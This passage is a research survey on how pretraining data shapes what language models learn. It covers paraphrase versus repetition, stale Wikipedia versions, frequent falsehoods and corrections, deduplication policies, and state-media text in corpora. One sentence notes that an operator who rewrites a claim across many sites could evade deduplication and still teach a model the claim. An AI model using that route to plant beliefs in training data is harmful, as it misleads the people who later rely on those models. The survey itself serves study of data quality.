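Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran such a test during pretraining in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of the open model OLMo and continued training them with the original data and settings. Every 100 steps, they added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the batch, the set of texts used for a single update of the model. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some in ten different wordings. They then measured the probability the model gave to the missing words in 1,800 test sentences. Some of these repeated a sentence from a passage, some reworded one, and some required the model to combine several sentences.

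Every exposure quickly raised the probability of the correct words, but part of the gain then faded. Identical copies gave larger gains on all three kinds of test, including the reworded sentences, but those gains faded faster. By step 2,000 the two treatments were at similar levels.

The difference in forgetting between identical copies and paraphrases was small and depended on the stage of training. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the slope measures the rate of forgetting. On tests with reworded sentences, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on 500 billion tokens had a slope of 0.25 after identical copies and 0.23 after paraphrases. At 1.5 trillion tokens, the slope was 0.21 for both. On tests with sentences that combined facts, the later model's slope was slightly steeper after paraphrases.

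Because gains fade, the interval between exposures matters. In a run of 500,000 steps, 40 scattered copies of a story would appear about 12,500 steps apart. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that beyond some interval, a model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns to state the fact. If so, deduplication can keep a model from learning a fact that appears only in identical reprints.

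Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger advantage for varied wording. They trained models on biographies of invented people, then on questions and answers about some of those people, and tested them with questions about the rest. A companion paper on knowledge manipulation, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports that models answered 9.7% of questions correctly when each person had a single biography, and 96.6% when each had five differently worded ones with shuffled sentences. Models can memorize a single biography but still fail to extract the facts from it. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training raised accuracy on single biographies to over 85%, so the low score was partly due to a lack of practice in answering questions.

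*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 texts, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048. In a further experiment with batches of 64, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies got better at drawing inferences from the text for about 20 exposures, then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. At a batch size of 256, the difference almost disappeared, probably because larger batches contain more unrelated text, which also prevents overfitting. OLMo's pretraining used large batches, so the small difference that Chang and colleagues found is probably the better guide to the effect of paraphrases in a web corpus.

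### Explanations add more than paraphrases

Paraphrases repeat a text's content sentence by sentence, but people also write about the same facts for other purposes, such as in tutorials or forum answers. To compare these kinds of variation, Lee, Huang and colleagues collected 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's training data ended. They used language models to rewrite each document as nine paraphrases, a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.

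The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on different mixtures of these texts, each with the same number of tokens about the documents. They then asked multiple-choice questions about facts in the original documents and conclusions that followed from those facts.

| Training text | Facts | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
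| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Models trained only on explanations scored highest, even though they never saw the original and the explanations contained the exact words of the answers less often than the original did. But these models were worse at filling in words missing from the original. The typical probability they gave to the correct words was about a seventh of that given by models trained on the repeated original, so the ranking of the two treatments would have been reversed on a test of verbatim recall.

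The benefit grew with model size and was almost absent at one billion parameters. Human-written explanations from the web showed a similar pattern, but that test covered only two documents.

The kind of variation also mattered in other recent experiments. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models from the Qwen3 family trained on one repeated statement of each fact scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Training on restatements, questions and implications cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained only on plain statements of facts never produced them correctly when the request was in list form. When 5% of the training facts appeared in various request forms, the models correctly produced 38% of the other facts in list form, despite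 having seen those facts only as statements. When paraphrased statements were used instead, the figure was 0.3%.

A web corpus already contains many lists, quizzes and forum answers, so a model can practice retrieving facts on pages about other subjects. This means that a news story may not need its own question-and-answer version for the model to use its facts, and that a dozen rewrites by news sites, which are mostly plain statements, may add little more than a dozen reprints would.

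### Reprints and rewrites after deduplication

Deduplication can remove reprints of a story but miss rewritten versions. Suppose 40 newspapers print an agency story word for word and five sites publish their own versions. Before deduplication, the rewrites are 5 of 45 texts, or 11%. If the software removes all but one of the reprints and misses the rewrites, the rewrites become 5 of 6 texts, or 83%, while total exposures to the story fall from 45 to six.

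Whether this is an improvement depends on where the five versions came from. MinHash leaves both independent reports and chatbot rewordings of the agency story in the corpus.

In the planting experiments by Shilov and colleagues, a paraphrase counted as only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, but those experiments measured how well models retained exact wording. Chang and colleagues found that ten paraphrases ended up about as effective as ten identical copies at teaching the fact itself. In principle, an operator who rewrites a claim for many sites can therefore avoid deduplication and still teach a model the claim.

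### How Dated Data found old versions

The web also contains many versions of pages that change over time. A model trained on all of them may learn what an article contained years ago better than what it contains now. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a way to detect this in finished models and then traced the cause in the training corpora.

Researchers downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, covering April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and lower values mean better prediction. For each month, the researchers dropped the most extreme 2.5% of values at each end and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the monthly averages to a range of 0 to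 1. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cutoff. It can differ from the reported cutoff, the date a developer stopped collecting data.

To check the method, they searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for copies of the same articles. They took the ten best search results for each article and kept those that differed from at least one monthly version by less than 20% in edit distance. They counted each match toward the month whose version it resembled most. The ten-result limit can leave out copies, so the counts show how copies are distributed across versions more reliably than how many copies there are.

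Three models trained on The Pile had a sharp minimum in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that The Pile's makers included and upsampled threefold. The RedPajama model had its minimum in mid-2019, although its corpus included a complete Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that corpus were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, where even new snapshots contain old text.

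FalconRW was trained only on web pages, and its developers excluded wikipedia.org. The model still predicted Wikipedia text best in versions from around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues found mirrored articles in the training data at other domains, so excluding the site's own address had not kept out its text, including outdated versions.

### Why old versions survive

Some of the copies that Cheng and colleagues found should have been easy to remove. RedPajama contained identical documents because its makers had deduplicated paragraphs with a method that missed some repetition. In C4, two documents with the same three-sentence passage both survived because their spacing differed. Other versions differed only in their citation numbers.

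Even MinHash can miss an old version when the edits are larger. Suppose that 5% of an article's words, scattered at random, have changed since 2019. Any given five-word sequence then has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being unchanged, which gives the two versions a Jaccard similarity of about 0.63. FineWeb's setting would catch such a pair only about 30% of the time. The articles in this study are edited more heavily than most, so the problem is probably smaller for the rest of Wikipedia.

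Deduplication can also shift a model's Wikipedia training text toward older versions. Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia, a model trained on The Pile, with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile. Deduplication had removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia but left altered older versions from Common Crawl. The sharp minimum disappeared, and the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date.

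When the software finds a cluster of copies, a developer can choose which version to keep. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled document. This should favor current text, but a recently crawled page can contain an old version. For example, if a mirror crawled in 2024 still had a 2019 copy of a Wikipedia article, the pipeline would keep that copy instead of the Wikipedia page crawled in 2023.

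### Later models and outdated answers

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the perplexity test on two OLMo 2 models and three from Meta's Llama 3 family, all with data up to December 2023. The minimums fell between September 2018 and November 2020, or 37 to 63 months before the data ended. These dates fit a corpus full of old Wikipedia versions, but only a count of those versions could confirm the cause.

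The same models had also learned from newer text. When the researchers gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and varied the year, the predicted verb switched from "was" to "is" or "will" close to the year the training data ended. Across 13 models, this estimate was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity. The verb test is therefore better for estimating when a whole corpus ends. Perplexity can still show which version of a particular source a model predicts best, which is what Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure.

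Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders the probabilities that the test needs. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. The researchers suggest that the first drop marks the end of an initial training phase. Another possible cause is that recent events have had less time to accumulate articles and repeat captures. The model also declined to answer almost half the questions from the middle period, so its scores reflect refusals as well as knowledge.

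A model can give an outdated answer by default even when it has learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on facts that had changed, keeping only cases where a model could produce the newer fact when the prompt included a time cue. Without the cue, the models gave the older fact a higher probability in 4.1% to 10.3% of these cases. The facts concerned who held a position, according to a summary in *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. The summary also reports that a one-line date at the start of the prompt restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of the failures.

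*Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical answers, suggests that frequent mentions of older reviews in the training data strengthen outdated knowledge. It found 144,493 mentions of the main journal for systematic medical reviews in the training data of OLMo 2, many on ordinary websites. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training one model with the old versions of the reviews and another without them.

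### When a false claim outnumbers a true one

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one condition, the errors were random and unrelated across problems. In the other, the incorrect solutions to all problems of a given type used the same false rule. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, a model that only matched frequencies would assign the correct answer a probability of 50%.

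A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the probability when the wrong solutions contained random errors. When each problem had four different wrong solutions, the correct answer received 36%, well above the 20% that its frequency would predict. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer generally gained no such advantage. The model preferred the false version in 72% of test pairs when the false rule appeared in 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it appeared in 80%.

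Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text did not favor the true version. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and results from mathematical rules may not carry over to news claims. The distinction between consistent and varied errors still applies to copying, because an error in an agency story is the same in every reprint, while reporters working separately tend to make different mistakes. Rewriting the story does not remove the consistent error's advantage if the rewrites preserve the error.

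### Frequency against the reliability of a source

A model could resist a frequent falsehood if it learned which sources are reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with equal numbers of texts for each version. The model preferred facts written in newspaper style to those written in social media style in 60.7% of comparisons, and facts from correctly spelled text to those from misspelled text in 59.5%. News agency text therefore has some advantage even without extra copies.

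The researchers then tested whether such preferences come from agreement with other texts. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added unattributed biographies that supported one group or the other. They measured the model's preference on different people, for whom the only evidence was one biography from each group. When the unattributed biographies had supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. As the split moved toward nine to one, it increasingly preferred the group with more support. The same method reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over the style of novels.

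Frequency and reliability are therefore hard to separate, because a model may give more weight to a source when other texts often agree with it. If other sites restate some of a publisher's reports, the model could also give more weight to that publisher's reports that nobody else has covered. The supporting biographies in this experiment varied in wording, so the experiment does not show whether identical reprints would have the same effect.

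Two further studies support the idea that models learn from patterns of reliability. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on conflicting descriptions from two invented outlets, along with examples that matched one outlet more often. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained on arithmetic by different invented authors could tell true equations from false ones only if some group of authors was consistently truthful.

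Real text contains a weak signal of this kind. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. This signal is preserved when a site reprints the whole article but lost when it copies only one claim.

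### Learning a correction

Corrections may not undo all the effects of a falsehood, even when they outnumber it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capitals and then on the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They also used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards. When the first stage had contained false statements instead of the true ones, this method found the right card 10.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% for models that had never trained on the falsehoods. When the first stage had contained both, the corrected models reached 82.7%. The web usually contains the true claim as well as the false one, so the smaller loss is probably more typical.

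They also trained a model on Facebook posts that falsely reported 183 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. When asked for general accounts of the fires, the model described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183.

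In a follow-up with constructed passages, the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58% of answers, even when the passage correctly gave the number as 24. Wording about charges never produced it. If a near-duplicate search puts the false and corrected versions in one cluster, the claim the model learns could therefore depend on which copy is kept.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies separately varies the number of copies, their wording and the number of independent sources. Chang and colleagues varied the number of copies and their wording but included no conflicting claim. Krestnikov varied how often a false rule appeared, without naming sources. Li, Cao and colleagues varied agreement between sources but always used several wordings.

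*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separates the effect of having more sources from the effect of repetition, but only for text in the prompt. It compares a civil registry's claim with a conflicting claim from two social media users, or from one user whose post appears twice. Repetition alone shifted the models' choices, and telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition corrected this only partly.

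A training version could use invented facts like those in *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for separating memorized text from acquired knowledge. A true claim would appear ten times in every condition. The false claim would appear 4, 40 or 400 times, in identical or varied wording, and from one named source or several, which makes 12 conditions. Training on each mixture before and after deduplication would show whether removing reprints helps the true claim or mainly favors rewritten falsehoods.

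## Comparisons of deduplication policies

Several teams have compared deduplication policies by training otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer copies removed. They scored the models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on topics such as school subjects and everyday reasoning. The results seem to conflict. Removing copies improved models in most comparisons, but in one of the largest, removing as many as possible helped very little.

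### Three policies

Some developers try to keep only one copy of each text in the whole corpus. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) argued that copies lead a model to memorize instead of generalize, and that the harm grows with model size. They were preparing text for models with 40 to 200 billion parameters, which they thought even a few duplicates might damage disproportionately. They removed near-duplicates with MinHash, then cut repeated passages of more than 50 tokens. Because they lacked the computing power to search the whole crawl at once, they split it into 100 parts and dropped any page whose address they had already kept in an earlier part.

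Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) argued in *SlimPajama-DC* that developers should search for duplicates across sources as well as within them. A developer who deduplicates C4 and other Common Crawl text separately will keep duplicate copies of any page that occurs in both. SlimPajama's makers searched all of RedPajama's sources together, which removed 64% of the Common Crawl portion and 46% of the computer code but only about 2% of the books and of Wikipedia.

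Other developers deduplicate each part of a corpus separately and accept the copies that remain across parts. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each snapshot separately because this gave better models than their attempt at global deduplication. *DataComp-LM* gives engineering as the main reason, since separate parts can run on separate machines, and lists the larger amount of surviving text as a further advantage.

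A third approach is to remove copies across the whole corpus, record how many there were, and then deliberately repeat some texts. The K2 Team did this with TxT360, the corpus behind its model. *K2-V2* explains that once every text is unique, any repetition in training is a design choice rather than an accident of crawling. FineWeb2 uses the same approach with different weights. *Fine PT-PT Web* stores a suggested weight with each document and lets the user decide whether to apply it.

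### Removing copies compared with keeping them all

For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six tests. Accuracy was 52.7% with raw web text, 54.3% after quality filtering, and 56.2% after both filtering and deduplication. Deduplication improved the accuracy of models with three billion parameters by a similar amount, from 58.2% to 59.8%. Penedo and colleagues also applied their deduplication method to four existing corpora without filtering them.

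| Corpus | Text removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCAR, 2021 version | 10.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| The Pile | 45.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR, 2022 version | 60.8% | 52.7% | 55.6% |

All four improved, and the two that lost the most text improved most. Deduplicating The Pile, however, had little effect on the Pythia models' benchmark scores.

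The comparison for SlimPajama is harder to interpret because its mix of sources also differs from RedPajama's. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 40.0 on four tests after training on SlimPajama, compared with 38.0 for one trained on the same number of tokens from RedPajama. But Common Crawl made up 73% of RedPajama and only 52% of SlimPajama, while the shares of books and Wikipedia were roughly twice as large in SlimPajama. Shen and colleagues also trained models on five other mixes of the same deduplicated text, and these models averaged between 37.6 and 38.6. Changing the mix alone therefore moved the average by as much as 2.4 points, more than the 2.0-point gap between the corpora.

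*DataComp-LM* holds more of these factors constant. It deduplicated 76 billion tokens in eight ways and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a sample of each version. Scores are averages over 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on text with all its copies scored 24.7, and those trained on the deduplicated versions scored between 25.0 and 26.8. Removing exact copies gave 26.0 and MinHash gave 25.6, but using both gave only 25.0. Since using both should not be worse than using either alone, differences of about a point are probably noise. The improvement across all eight versions is better evidence that deduplication helps than any single score.

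### FineWeb's test of global removal

These comparisons do not establish how much duplicate text should be removed. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they expected removing copies across all 96 snapshots to give the best model. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backward, deleting from each older one any document that matched one they had already kept. The oldest snapshots lost about 90% of their text, and the corpus shrank from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion.

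"The FineWeb Datasets" tests global deduplication by training two models on each version of the corpus, with different random samples of text to reduce the influence of chance. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens, and scores were averaged over eight benchmarks. Models trained on globally deduplicated text scored little better than those trained on text with no deduplication, and much worse than those trained on RefinedWeb.

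They then examined a snapshot from late 2013. Global removal had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and deleted about 460 billion. The researchers deduplicated the deleted text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on the kept text and another on the deleted text. The deleted text produced the better model. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

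Global removal kept a copy of each good page in a newer snapshot. The text left in the 2013 snapshot came from pages that had no match in any later snapshot, and many of those had disappeared from the web because they were poor. Global removal therefore reduced the weight of good pages in the corpus relative to poor ones.

Penedo and colleagues next deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. The researchers then tried four lighter methods of removing duplicates across all the separately deduplicated snapshots.

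| Further removal | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one page per address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| Keep one occurrence of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| Keep one occurrence of each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |
| Keep one occurrence of each line of ten words or more, then drop documents with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |

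All four produced worse models than per-snapshot removal alone. Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mostly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

### Why stricter removal can give a worse corpus

Suppose a crawl has 100 good articles, each captured in 20 snapshots, and 900 poor pages captured once each. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot leaves 2,000 copies of good articles among 2,900 documents, or 69%. Removing them across all snapshots leaves 100 good articles among 1,000 documents, or 10%, so the model trains on less repeated text but a much larger share of poor pages.

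On this account, the 900 poor pages cause the trouble, and a developer could remove them with a better quality filter. FineWeb tested global removal before adding its stronger filters, so the test can't show how global removal would have done afterward. RefinedWeb had removed repeat visits to the same address, and its corpus scored as well as per-snapshot FineWeb, so strict removal evidently doesn't always produce a poor corpus.

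*DataComp-LM* compares the policies more directly. It ran a Bloom filter on a tenth of its crawl, once across the whole sample and once within each of 32 parts, then kept only documents that a quality classifier rated highly. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.7 on the 22 tests after global deduplication and 40.6 after deduplication within parts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, they scored 27.1% and 26.3%. The differences are small enough to be chance, but global deduplication did no visible harm once a classifier had discarded poor pages. However, it removed much more text. Projected to the full crawl, it would leave 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 3.9 trillion for deduplication within parts.

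The final DataComp-LM corpus, which its developers describe as deduplicated in 100 separate parts, still contained so many near-duplicates that a MinHash search across the whole corpus would have removed 85% of its 3.2 billion documents. Models trained on it still performed very well for their size and training compute. The researchers suggest that duplication may do harm only in very large amounts, or that strict deduplication may remove many good documents. They leave the question to later work.

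The small size of the test runs also biases the comparison in favor of keeping leftover copies. FineWeb's models trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, or 1.75%. A page with one copy in each of 96 snapshots would appear 1.7 times on average in such a run, but 96 times in a full pass through the data. The test could therefore measure the benefit of giving persistent pages more weight, but hardly any of the harm that Chudnovsky and colleagues found from heavy repetition. Penedo and colleagues made a similar point by simulating 100 identical snapshots, in which a sample of a billion tokens contained almost no repeated documents.

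### Upsampling by copy count

If copied pages are often better, a developer can delete the duplicates and then restore some of the text's weight by repeating it in training. The K2 Team trained three times on each web text that had 2 to 5 copies before deduplication, five times on those with 6 to 100, eight times on those with 101 to 1,000, and ten times on those with more. According to *K2-V2*, the team chose these values by judgment after small preliminary experiments.

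Penedo and colleagues objected in their work on FineWeb2 that this scheme favors the most-copied documents, which they found were generally of lower quality. They also pointed out that smaller corpora have smaller clusters, so fixed thresholds will not suit every language.

Their tests covered nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each language, they trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on text before and after global deduplication. Scores generally rose, but the gains varied widely, and in some languages scores hardly changed. How well resourced a language was did not predict its gain. Even the languages that gained little from deduplication benefited when the researchers then upsampled by copy count. These results don't reverse the finding for English, because they compare global deduplication with no deduplication, not with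 per-snapshot deduplication.

The researchers used their quality filters to set the weights. In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of both the documents that occurred only once and the most-copied 0.1%. Documents with a moderate number of copies passed more often. Most of the other languages they checked had the same U-shaped pattern, though the best cluster size varied with the size of the corpus. They also trained models on documents from separate ranges of cluster size, and the results agreed closely with the rejection rates.

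The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, and any size with an above-average rate gets 1. Sizes in between get intermediate weights. For example, if the filters reject 40% of all documents but only 20% at the best cluster size, a linear scale would give a cluster size with a 30% rejection rate a weight of 5.5.

The objection to K2-V2's weights applies to little of its training text. Web texts with more than 100 copies, which get weights of 8 or 10, make up about 0.4% of the K2 training mix, including versions to which the team added questions and answers. Web texts with 2 to 100 copies, which get weights of 3 or 5, make up 49%. Even if the weights of 8 and 10 are too high, the weights of 3 and 5 affect the model's training far more, and the two teams broadly agree that text copied this often should get extra weight.

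### Persistence and spread

The main dispute is whether deduplication should depend on why a text has copies. The number of copies alone does not distinguish an article that editors chose to reprint from a cookie notice or spam.

Salesforce's *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang et al., 2025) separates some of the causes of duplication by recording the number of snapshots in which a document appears, as a measure of longevity, and the number of domains, as a measure of breadth. A cluster of 35 documents might be a news story that 35 papers ran in the same week, or one staff page that the crawler saved 35 times. With separate counts, the news story has one snapshot and 35 domains, while the staff page has 35 snapshots and one domain. K2-V2's scheme gives both clusters a weight of 5, although its developers describe the number of years that a document persists as the sign of quality.

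The two counts alone can't identify boilerplate, since a standard legal notice may appear on many domains for years. Nijkamp and colleagues therefore combine the counts with scores from quality classifiers. They report that documents with more copies were often better in their own experiments too.

They also criticize leaving copies in a corpus. In their view, incomplete deduplication is a form of undeclared upsampling, and makers of public corpora have an incentive to use it because it can raise benchmark scores. A researcher comparing two corpora then can't tell whether one has better documents or just more copies of its good ones.

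Other signs of popularity have not proved reliable either. *DataComp-LM* divided web text into five groups by PageRank, a measure of how prominently other sites link to a site. No group produced a better model than a random sample of all five.

### A wire story under each policy

A hypothetical wire story shows how much the policies differ for one text. Suppose the crawler saves 40 copies over four snapshots. Twenty-five are identical, ten have light edits, and five are rewrites, each saved once, that share too little wording to match anything. The first 35 form one cluster, with members in all four snapshots. For comparison, the table also includes a legal notice with 2,000 slightly different versions spread over the four snapshots, and a page of advertising keywords saved once. The numbers count how many times each text appears in one pass over the finished corpus.

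| Text | No removal | Per-snapshot removal | Global removal | K2-V2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical and edited copies | 35 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rewrites | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wire story in total | 40 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Legal notice | 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Keyword page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If K2-V2's first pass, which removes exact copies, reduces the 25 identical copies to one, the cluster has 11 members instead of 35, but its weight is still 5. The total of 10 is a minimum, because the K2 Team also trained on a second version of documents that passed its quality filter, with generated questions and answers added at the end. Under FineWeb2's method, the cluster could have any weight from 1 to 10, depending on how the filters treat clusters of that size. If each rewrite has a weight of 1, the total would be between 6 and 15.

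If all five rewrites contain the same mistake, correct copies outnumber incorrect ones 35 to 5 before deduplication. Per-snapshot removal leaves 4 correct copies and 5 incorrect ones, while global removal leaves 1 correct copy and 5 incorrect ones. K2-V2's weights produce a tie.

### Which copy survives

The example treats the 35 matching copies as interchangeable, but a local editor may have cut a paragraph or added a correction. Within each snapshot, FineWeb's software keeps a random member of the cluster. Suppose 3 of the 35 copies include a correction. If the software chose one copy for the whole corpus, it would keep a corrected one 9% of the time. If it chose separately in each of four snapshots, with the same proportion of corrected copies in each, it would keep at least one corrected copy about 30% of the time. The duplicates left across snapshots therefore preserve some of the differences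 between copies, as well as giving the article more weight in the corpus.

K2-V2's pipeline keeps documents from curated sources over those from Common Crawl, and newer documents over older ones. The first rule should help with the outdated Wikipedia mirrors that Cheng and colleagues traced, since the pipeline keeps the encyclopedia's own text over any copy that matches it. The second favors corrected versions if the crawler saved them after the originals. The choice of which copy to keep also matters more under this policy because, in the wire example, the model trains on the surviving version five times, including any mistakes.

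Nijkamp and colleagues keep several variants from each cluster instead of one. This lets them use different versions of a document when they upsample it, which they expect to give the model more varied wording. Keeping several variants would also make it more likely that both the original and corrected versions of a story stay in the corpus, though the original might still outnumber the correction.

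### Removing repeated passages

In the DataComp-LM tests, models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 26.6 when only repeated passages were removed from their training text and 25.6 when only MinHash was used, a difference the researchers consider within the range of chance. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested three ways of handling a repeated passage: cutting it, dropping the whole document, and keeping it but not training the model to predict it. Their benchmark scores did not differ significantly between the three.

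The minimum length of a passage matters more. Some versions of the DataComp-LM filter could delete repeated paragraphs as short as five tokens. A 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% on MMLU with that minimum and 44.3% with a minimum of 13. The two runs also used different numbers of parts (32 and 10), but *DataComp-LM* attributes the lower score to the deletion of short lines in lists. For example, thousands of recipes may call for "1 stick of butter". The filter deletes that line from all but the first, and the remaining instructions no longer make sense.

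The average over the 22 tests fell only slightly, from 45.3 to 44.5. A developer who checked only that average would have adopted a setting that damages recipes, exam questions and other texts made of short lines.

### Effects on style and genre

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of which styles, values or claims a deduplication policy favors. The tests used to evaluate FineWeb measure school knowledge and common sense, and Penedo and colleagues note that those used for FineWeb2 do not measure bias or diversity. SlimPajama's comparison included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The RedPajama model scored 34.3, and a model trained only on SlimPajama's Common Crawl text scored 34.8. When Shen and colleagues replaced 9% of that text with computer code, the score rose to 38.6. The mix of sources apparently mattered much more than deduplication.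 TruthfulQA also does not cover disputed news events.

The effects on style therefore have to be inferred from how often each text appears in training. Without deduplication, legal notices, login messages and other templates with thousands of copies gain the most.

Per-snapshot removal favors pages that stay online for years, such as encyclopedia articles, manuals and terms of service. It keeps only one copy of a text within each snapshot, so a news agency story on 300 sites counts the same as a story on one. Agency stories still accumulate copies across snapshots if newspapers keep their archives online and the crawler returns to at least one of them.

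Global deduplication favors text that exists only once, including local reporting, personal blogs and forum discussions, but also pages so poor that nobody copied or kept them. A news agency loses the extra weight of its reprints but still publishes many different stories every day. After two rounds of deduplication, news media account for 41% of the tokens in *Fine PT-PT Web* and blogs for almost 44%. The archive behind that corpus collects some news sites daily, and deduplication did not correct this collection bias.

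K2-V2's weights probably favor news agency stories, reference articles and other texts with a moderate number of copies. Legal text and templates can get the highest weight per document, but they have few distinct versions and so take up little of the training mix. FineWeb2's method reduces their weight further. It also carries over the biases of its filters, which check features such as end-of-line punctuation and word repetition, so it probably favors continuous prose over verse, tables and lists.

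Some templated pages remain under all three policies. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that MinHash had not matched, such as salary calculators for different states and tax pages for different jurisdictions. These pages share a structure but differ in enough details to count as unique texts.

Embeddings can find such pages, but using them risks deleting specialist documents that naturally share vocabulary. GPT-4o classified 37.5% of the most similar pairs as false matches. Li and colleagues reduced this to 28% by deleting a document only when its total similarity to several others was high enough. In an earlier test, the DataComp-LM researchers used embeddings to discard a quarter of their documents, and the resulting model was worse.

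For many languages, deduplication policy matters less than the shortage of sources. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, even after global deduplication. A model trained on those corpora will probably learn mostly scriptural and encyclopedic prose, whether or not the developer upsamples documents by copy count.

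## Studies of political slant and values

To study a model's political attitudes, researchers ask it about leaders and institutions and judge how favorable the answers are. Tracing a favorable answer to copied text is harder because outsiders can't see most training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues attempted this for Chinese state media in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They conclude that government control of the media already influences commercial models through their training data, but acknowledge that no single study is decisive.

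### From government scripts to web pages

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party and other central bodies send newspapers finished texts with instructions to print them. Both party and commercial papers print these scripts. This resembles syndicating agency stories, except that editors have no choice. In earlier research, part of the team examined about 10 million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 and attributed 530,694 of them to scripts. In a sample from 46 newspapers, at least 30 sometimes printed the same script on the same day.

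The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media. They then looked for its wording in 189.5 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, a public training corpus in 167 languages.

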